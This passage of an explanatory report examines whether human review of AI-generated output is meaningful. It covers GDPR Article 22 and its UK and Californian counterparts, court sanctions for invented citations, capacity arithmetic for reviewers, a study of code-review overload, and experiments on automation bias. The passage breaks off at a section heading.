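*CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), a voluntary EU code of practice, covers how to show that proper review took place in a section prepared by a working group under Anja Bechmann. Signatories without existing editorial procedures commit to a policy that names the person with editorial responsibility and outlines the measures and staff they devote to review. They do not have to document the review of each text. This spares small publishers a good deal of paperwork, but a publisher could have a sound policy on file even if its editors only skim the texts.

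Staffing figures would at least let an inspector do a rough calculation. If two editors each work seven hours a day and the site publishes 400 generated articles a day, they have about two minutes per article, even if they do nothing else. Few people could check the facts of a news article in that time.

### When a decision is no longer solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan or a benefit. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a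 view and contest the decision.

An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 may therefore put a person into the process. In *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, advised that this oversight has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's result without influencing it does not count as meaningful oversight.

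In December 2023 the Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores for how likely people were to repay and passed them to lenders, one of which refused the claimant a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the lender often could not explain a score it had not calculated.

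The judgment matters for generative AI because a model's output often reaches the decision-maker as a recommendation. Suppose a supplier's model reads each application for housing support, summarises it and recommends approval or refusal, and caseworkers follow the recommendation in 99 cases out of 100. The model may be right, but if the caseworkers rarely open the application, the agency would struggle to show that a person made the decision. It is less certain how far the ruling extends beyond scores that one company sells to another.

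The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. These were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until the legislators agree, Article 22 of the GDPR applies as it stands.

UK law is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the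 health records in many benefits claims.

The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, was written under the earlier rules. It says that for their involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An organisation should check for newer guidance before relying on this, particularly as ministers can now make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

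California's definition is the most exact of the three. The state's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, for example about jobs, housing, credit or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

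- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that meets this test for a decision avoids the duties that apply to automated decisions, such as giving notice beforehand and, in many cases, letting people opt out. Businesses therefore have an incentive to describe a quick approval as human involvement. The second condition is the hardest to meet when there are many decisions to review. A recruiter who sees only a model's summary of each candidate has analysed the output but not the application it summarises.

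### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing in US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which applies professional rules to generative AI, allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. But before lawyers submit material to a court, they must review the output, including its citations, and correct the errors.

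The best-known failure of human review is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting filing, which cited cases that did not exist. The colleague had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up the cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. The Commission's guidelines now exclude this kind of nominal review for published text.

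In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but had not read it before filing. The court stated that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

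Lawyers cannot pass the duty to someone else either. In a 2025 judgment covering the cases of *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, the High Court in London considered a filing in which 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred him to his regulator and reminded lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

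The duty at least covers material that is easy to check. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, although checking that it supports the argument takes longer. At five minutes each, the 23 quotations in *Noland* would have taken just under two hours to check. A firm that uses AI to file ten times as many briefs needs ten times as long to check them.

### Where the law permits selective review

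Checking a sample of the citations in a court filing is not enough, because the lawyer is responsible for all of them. Sampling is also not enough for biometric identifications that a deployer wants to act on, unless the exemption applies, or for text on matters of public interest that a publisher wants to leave unlabelled. A publisher can review half its articles, but it must still label the rest.

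Articles 14 and 26 are more flexible. They allow a deployer of a high-risk system to review selected outputs if this is proportionate to the risk and consistent with the provider's instructions. Reviewing only some outputs would need a strong justification for a system that decides who receives housing support, and AESIA generally prefers validation of each high-risk action.

Under the data protection rules, how many cases a person must review depends on what the organisation claims. If the benefits agency says that a person makes every decision, a person has to consider every case properly. If caseworkers examine only one case in twenty, the other nineteen decisions are solely automated, and the agency needs a legal basis for them and the required safeguards. Acknowledging the automation may be more honest than having caseworkers approve each case in two minutes, but the agency still needs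 staff to reconsider decisions when claimants ask for a person to intervene. If the system decides 2,000 cases a day and 2 per cent of claimants ask, caseworkers have 40 cases to reconsider. At half an hour each, that is 20 hours of work a day.

These duties to review each output probably do not cover the agency's ordinary replies, which explain decisions that caseworkers have already made. General administrative law still applies to the replies, and a claimant who misses a deadline because of a wrong letter may have a remedy. But the agency has to decide for itself how many of those letters to read and how long to spend on each.

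## Calculating how much review a deployment needs

An agency that has to decide how many letters to read can start with arithmetic. Four quantities give a first estimate of how many errors will reach claimants:

- N, the volume, is the number of outputs in a period
- p, the error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong
- c, the coverage, is the share of outputs that a person reviews
- d, the detection rate, is the share of the errors put before reviewers that they catch.

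The system produces N × p errors. If reviewers see a share c of the outputs, they have about N × p × c errors in front of them and catch N × p × c × d. The rest take effect:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)

The formula assumes that errors are as common among the reviewed outputs as among the rest, which is true on average if the agency picks outputs at random. If the agency instead uses triage to send caseworkers the riskiest letters, it should replace c with the share of all errors that end up in the reviewed letters. The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and add none of their own.

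Reviewers miss N × p × (1 − d) errors even at full coverage. The agency can only reduce that number by improving detection, using a more accurate system or producing less output.

An agency can usually take N and c from its logs. It has to check a sample carefully to estimate p, and test reviewers with errors it knows about to estimate d. Until it has done both, it should run the calculation with both pessimistic and optimistic figures.

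### A worked example

Suppose a large benefits agency generates 20,000 draft letters a day. All figures here are hypothetical. Two per cent of the drafts are wrong, or 400 a day. A proper review takes three minutes, which is only realistic if the screen shows the relevant facts and rules next to the draft. The twelve-minute check described earlier would require four times as much reviewing time.

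Reading every draft takes 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on review, the agency needs 167 reviewers on duty every day, and more on the payroll to cover leave and training. With a detection rate of 0.8, they catch 320 errors and miss 80.

Now suppose the agency has only twenty reviewers, with a combined 120 hours a day. Reviewing every draft would leave them about 22 seconds for each. If the detection rate falls to 0.2 at that speed, 320 errors go undetected. (The next section covers real reviewers' detection rates.) If they instead spend three minutes each on a random 12 per cent of the drafts, or 2,400 letters, their detection rate is 0.8 again, but coverage is only 0.12, and about 362 errors go undetected.

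On these figures, skimming every letter catches 80 errors a day, while reading a few properly catches 38. When reviewing time is fixed and errors are evenly spread, the number caught depends on the detection rate divided by the time spent on each draft. Skimming catches more here as long as its detection rate is above 0.8 × 0.12, or roughly 10 per cent.

Whether the detection rate stays above 10 per cent depends on the kind of error. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review adds less to the detection rate than the one before, so a team catches the most errors by spreading its time thinly. That is plausible for a missing payment amount, which a reader may notice at a glance. But a reviewer can only recognise a wrong appeal deadline by comparing it with the rules, and 22 seconds may be too short for that. For such errors, the detection rate could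 stay near zero until the reviewer has spent a minute or two, and reviewing the 12 per cent sample would then catch more. The agency could also use the sample to estimate its error rate.

### Four responses to a shortfall

If proper review would take more hours than the reviewers have, the agency can add reviewers, spend less time on each draft, review a smaller share of the drafts or produce fewer of them. The table applies each option to the example.

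| Response | Reviewers | Drafts generated | Drafts reviewed | Time for each | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 167 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 minutes | 80 |
| Less time each | 20 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 22 seconds | 320 |
| Lower coverage | 20 | 20,000 | 2,400 | 3 minutes | 362 |
| Less output | 20 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3 minutes | 10 |

The last row understates the total work if the other 17,600 claimants still need a letter. If caseworkers wrote those letters at fifteen minutes each, the work would take 4,400 hours a day, more than four times as long as reviewing every generated draft, and caseworkers make mistakes too. Cutting output is most useful for letters that nobody needs or that standard text can replace, such as acknowledgements.

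Unlike the other responses, spending less time on each draft can happen without anyone deciding to do it. If the number of drafts doubles and staffing stays the same, reviewers under pressure to clear the queue will read faster. Managers can notice this early by multiplying the number of drafts by the time a proper review takes and comparing the result with the hours available.

The agency can also work backwards from a target. If it accepts at most 100 escaped errors a day, c × d must be at least 0.75. With a detection rate of 0.8, this requires about 94 per cent coverage and 157 reviewers. With a detection rate of 0.7, even full coverage would let 120 errors through, so hiring more people to review in the same way would not meet the target.

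### Why reviewers need spare time

In the example, 167 reviewers have 1,002 hours a day for 1,000 hours of work. Drafts arrive unevenly, and some take longer to review than others. When several difficult letters arrive together, a queue forms, and the reviewers have too little spare time to clear it.

Bartolucci and Vivo apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI drafts. The average wait before review begins is:

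average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × variability × average review time

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of available reviewing time that incoming work takes up. The variability factor is 1 if the standard deviation of review times equals their average, and higher if they vary more. The formula assumes that work arrives at random.

For example, a caseworker with her own queue takes an average of three minutes to review a draft, and the variability factor is 1. If 16 drafts arrive in an hour, she is busy 80 per cent of the time. The first factor is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so drafts wait 12 minutes on average. If 19 arrive in an hour, she is busy 95 per cent of the time, the first factor is 19, and the average wait is 57 minutes, almost five times as long. At 20 drafts an hour, work arrives as fast as she can do it and the queue has no stable length. A large team that shares one queue has shorter waits at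 the same utilisation, but its waits also rise steeply as it approaches full utilisation.

Missed errors add to the reviewers' work when they come back as complaints and corrections. Suppose a quarter of the 320 errors that the twenty skimming reviewers missed come back to the same team, and each takes half an hour to fix. The fixes take 40 of the team's 120 hours and leave about 14 seconds for each new draft instead of 22. The team will then probably miss more errors, and some of those will come back too.

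In the model, AI drafting relieves an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, and only if enough of the work goes through the AI system. Congestion also gives reviewers a reason to check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. It then becomes rational to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread. Bartolucci and Vivo derive both results mathematically, which doesn't establish whether reviewers actually behave this way.

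### What happened when a company doubled its output

Code review is a good place to look for an answer because software teams record who reviewed each change. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before the developer merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

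By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company's total pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
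| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment also rose, by about two thirds, so reviewers as a group did more work, but it covered a smaller share of the output. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so they suggest less thorough review but don't prove it.

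The delays look much like what queueing theory predicts. Before volume rose sharply, 90% of merged pull requests with a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall delivery times recovered, but He and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of changes that bypassed this kind of review.

The measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly.

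A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to undo them, and the rate should have risen. He and colleagues also found that the company's developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after adjusting for how busy the developers were.

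But developers revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault and prefers undoing the change to repairing it. The revert rate therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. If the share of faulty changes stays the same while volume triples, three times as many faulty changes get through.

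The flat revert rate also doesn't show whether the lost human review mattered. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults people no longer looked for, or people may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The data come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on its coding tools.

Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged open-source pull requests written by people together with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of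 code fell for every type of change, which may mean that reviewers paid less attention, though longer code would also lower the figure. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, pull requests from four of the five coding agents examined attracted more comments on average than those written by people.

### Does persistent overload make review nominal?

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) makes the most general argument that hiring cannot solve the problem. Proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one at the required depth, and C is the reviewing time available. In the example with twenty reviewers, V × L is 1,000 hours and C is 120. Naito argues that if V × L persistently exceeds C, the outputs are reviewed in name only.

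An organisation may not notice a fall in the detection rate, because it only learns of the errors its reviewers catch. When the rate in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the agency records 80 errors a day instead of 320. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement in the drafting system.

The argument against hiring is that a load growing by a constant percentage each year must eventually overtake capacity that grows by a constant amount. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers and then hiring no more delays that point by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth delays it longer, which is why Naito prefers limiting the flow of work into review.

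The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on conditions that many deployments do not meet. Naito restricts the argument to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people remain accountable, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices are an example. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The benefits agency differs because it controls its own drafting tool and has a limited number of claimants. If its volume levels off, one round of hiring could be enough, although claimants who use AI themselves might write to it more often.

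The best support for a link between review time and quality comes from research on patent examiners that Naito cites. When promotion left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The software company that He and colleagues studied provides partial support. Its reviewers were overloaded for months, and a smaller share of the code received comments. But they still commented on about a fifth of the changes, so review became more selective but was not a formality everywhere. The study did not measure how many errors reviewers missed. Software also provides imperfect evidence, because automated tests can check part of it.

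Naito acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the inequality V × L ≤ C against real institutions. It is still useful as a planning check because an agency can calculate both sides from its own records.

### Caps on output and caseloads

Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, an earlier preprint that had not been through peer review, proposes several limits for high-risk work:

- a fixed maximum number of AI-assisted cases that one person may approve in a day
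- software that does not let people approve several items at once
- regular changes of task, so that reviewers do not grow used to the style of AI output
- a ceiling on how much of a process the AI system handles and how much it produces.

In the example, the caseload cap would be 120 drafts per reviewer per day, based on six hours of review at three minutes per draft. The cap and the ban on batch approval follow from the arithmetic. The case for rotating tasks is weaker because it depends on a theory, not tested in the preprint, about how reviewers adapt to AI output.

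*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a design based on this idea for institutions that receive submissions from the public. The design caps the total time reviewers spend in a period instead of the number of items, because people tend to put more into each item when the number is limited. Similarly, after the European Patent Office introduced higher fees in 2008 for long lists of claims (the statements that define what a patent protects), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

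The design also scores each submission by features that anyone can count, such as pages or claims. A submission that scores high or exceeds its author's allowance is subject to an extra requirement. In Naito's example, a person whose identity has been verified has to wait at an office for several hours for each such submission. Naito does not recommend this version, partly because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

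In a simulation, combining the score with limits on submissions delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years. No institution has tried the design, so Naito had to assume the ranges for these figures, and the simulation cannot show that the design would work.

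An organisation that generates its own output can apply the simpler parts of this approach on their own. It can limit reviewing hours, count a draft as reviewed only if the reviewer has checked it to the required depth, and carry unfinished drafts over to the next day. Naito suggests setting the limit by plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and staying well below the point where errors begin to rise. Periodic tests that seed known errors among real outputs can show whether detection gets worse later.

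A cap protects the quality of review but does not reduce the work. If the agency's tool produces 20,000 drafts a day and its twenty reviewers finish 2,400, the backlog after one day is 17,600 drafts, more than seven days of work. After five days it is 88,000, and a new draft would wait more than seven working weeks. The agency therefore also has to limit how many drafts the tool produces or decide which ones can go out without review.

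## How many errors reviewers catch and what raises the number

The worked example uses assumed catch rates of 80 per cent for reviewers who spend three minutes on a draft and 20 per cent for those who skim it. Researchers can measure the real rate by giving reviewers AI output with known errors and counting how many they catch. In the two experiments that give a rate for AI-generated text or assessments, reviewers caught between a third and a half of the errors.

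### Experiments with known errors

The experiment most like the benefits agency's work involved doctors answering patients. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four.

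That is a detection rate of about one third. If the agency's caseworkers read all 20,000 drafts a day and caught errors at that rate, about 267 of the 400 errors would reach claimants, instead of the 80 in the example.

In a survey, 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 80 per cent that they reduced cognitive workload, so a manager judging the tool by user satisfaction would have seen no problem. The sample was small and the patients were not real. In practice, doctors may be more careful with patients they know, or less careful at the end of a long clinic. *From authoring to editing*, an article on software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, points out that studies of real use measure documentation time and the burden on clinicians, but not whether clinicians catch errors.

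In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested reviewers of AI-generated assessments. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

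The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the 26 altered scores that the researchers judged valid for the test. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point errors, which were the largest. They also disagreed with 10 per cent of the scores that were roughly correct. When most outputs are right, false alarms like these take up a lot of reviewers' time. At the same rates, the agency's caseworkers would query 176 wrong drafts a day and 1,960 correct ones. The false-alarm rate for letters might well be lower, because a deadline is less a matter of opinion than the quality of a video.

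*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases for the doctors given errors and 90.5 per cent for the others.

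These figures are not detection rates, because a doctor could reach the wrong diagnosis without the advice or the right one by ignoring it, and only about 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the researchers assigned the doctors at random, so the trial is good evidence that the wrong advice caused the loss. Half of the recommendations given to the affected group were sound, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average.

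Reviewers have done much better with some other automated output. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinicians' speech into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In an older study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted wrong automated readings of heart traces in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected them in the rest. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, and a clinician who was in the room remembers what was said. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. The agency should therefore expect a different detection rate for each kind of error, and should not use the rate for misspelt names to estimate how often reviewers will notice missing appeal rights.

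Comparable figures for code and legal text are scarce. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review code with deliberately inserted faults, but did not measure how many faults they found. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. This count includes only errors that reached the courts. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from it.

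### Why reviewers miss errors

The trial in Pakistan is direct evidence of automation bias with generative output. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows more clearly how strong the bias can be, although it used suggested categories rather than generated text. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

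| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one.

One explanation is that reviewers put in less effort. Linda Skitka and colleagues, who studied the bias in aviation, argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that a reviewer who overrates the system that wrote the draft checks less and lets more errors through. A caseworker who has approved fifty good letters has some reason to trust the next one, and she saves several minutes by not opening the rules.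 Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the habit is hard to break with a reminder.

Some causes of missed errors lie outside the reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) draws on psychological research to argue that system design, motivation and the organisation all contribute. Two equally careful caseworkers could have different detection rates if one has the claimant's file on the same screen and the other has to request it.

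Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines with time even if the watcher does not trust the machine. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported when it made a double jump, and they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. It is unclear how far this applies to reviewing generated text. Reading letters is more varied than watching a pointer, which may slow the decline, but a caseworker who reviews drafts for six hours works much longer than the doctors in Pakistan did. None of the experiments above measured whether detection fell over a working day.

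People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

The experiments with generative output have mostly avoided this difficulty by including many errors, such as 4 in 18 patient messages and 3 in 6 diagnostic cases. At the agency, 1 letter in 50 is wrong. If rarity affects readers as it affects visual searchers, the agency's detection rate will be lower than the experiments suggest. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that its own test cannot address the question, because even at a 5 per cent error rate it had only one defective draft. The effect of rarity on reviewers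 of generated text is therefore a reasonable inference from visual search.

An organisation should still want a more accurate system. In the visual-search experiments, people missed 16 per cent of the tools when one image in ten had one, or 16 tools per 1,000 images. When one image in a hundred had one, they missed a larger share of the tools but only 3 per 1,000 images, because there were far fewer to miss. The agency risks overestimating what review contributes if it keeps using the old detection rate after the drafting system improves.

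Fluency has the weakest evidence of the four explanations. Confident, well-written text plausibly seems more reliable than it is, and NEJM Clinician describes a "fluency trap". But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. A proper test would give reviewers the same error in polished and in clumsy prose. Until someone runs that test, fluency is a good reason to check facts against a source, but no particular share of the missed errors can be attributed to it.

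### Whether review can make results worse

The largest synthesis of research on people working with AI suggests that reviewers can add errors of their own. The formula for escaped errors did not account for these.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did worse on tasks that involved making decisions, such as classifying an image. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content than on decision tasks, but their gain over the better of the two alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and only about a tenth of the measurements came from such tasks.

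Doctors using a language model can do worse than the model alone. In a trial of 50 American doctors described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a model had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent, and those without it had 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model must have failed to ask for some of its good advice, or rejected it.

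The same can happen at the agency. Suppose caseworkers catch a third of the 400 wrong drafts, which removes 133 errors a day. If they also introduce a mistake into 1 per cent of the 19,600 correct drafts, they add 196, and claimants would have been better off with the unreviewed letters. When most drafts are right, reviewers who spoil even a small share of them can add more errors than they remove.

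The meta-analysis is consistent with review being useful. Combinations of people and AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, which is the relevant comparison for an agency whose caseworkers used to write every letter themselves. An agency that already uses the tool and is deciding whether to add reviewers needs the comparison with AI alone, where the result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination tended to gain. A caseworker with the rules open should be better than a language model at checking an appeal deadline, but perhaps not at judging whether the letter is clear.

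The experiments also mostly measured average performance. An agency might accept slightly worse letters on average if its reviewers reliably stopped the few that would cause someone to lose their home. The meta-analysis did not cover the other purposes of review, such as learning how often the system fails.

### More time and an independent first judgment

The effect of giving reviewers more time, the most obvious remedy, depends on how they use it. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. The practitioners looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 per cent in the more complex code, but their scanning pattern, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Twenty of the 32 said they judged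 labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

More time did seem to help the patent examiners mentioned earlier. Unlike rereading a draft, a patent search compares the application with outside evidence. Extra minutes at the agency are therefore most likely to help if caseworkers spend them checking the draft against the claimant's file.

Careful review takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. If careful review of a draft takes longer than writing from scratch, there is no reason to generate the draft.

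Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that make people think before they accept AI advice, including one that asks for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that users will press employers to remove them.

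The experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own ratings before seeing the AI scores, and the errors planted in those scores had little influence on their final ratings. After seeing an altered AI score, they revised 21 per cent of their 312 ratings, but only 17 per cent of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the wrong value. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI scores from the start, so rating first may not be why the errors had little influence.

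Before opening a generated letter, a caseworker could list the payment amount and appeal deadline from the file. Writing the whole letter first would make the tool unnecessary. If making this list adds one minute to each of 20,000 drafts, the agency needs 56 more reviewers. The list would probably help reviewers catch most wrong deadlines, but it would not help them catch errors in anything it leaves out.

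### Prompts, explanations and warnings

On-screen prompts are cheaper, but the evidence for them is weak. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the tasks each contained one planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

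The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than the group that considered failures. The effect was modest (Cramér's V of 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". A prompt can therefore take up reviewers' time without improving on an ordinary button, so an organisation should test the exact wording before adding a prompt to every review.

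*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased model answers greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from AI help, and that adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

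It makes sense that sources work better than explanations, because an explanation comes from the same system as the error and may repeat it, while a link to the rule lets the caseworker see for herself that the deadline is one month. Links also make a proper check faster, as the three-minute review in the worked example assumes. But a link only helps someone who opens it, and it cannot point to a fact that the letter leaves out.

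Reviewers have done measurably better when warned about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated these case ratings from the ratings of three other models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be small. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the warnings on individual cases.

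Warnings can also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written comments. They found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time. A caseworker who follows up every remark about tone may have less attention left for checking the deadline.

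### Training, rotation and the authority to reject

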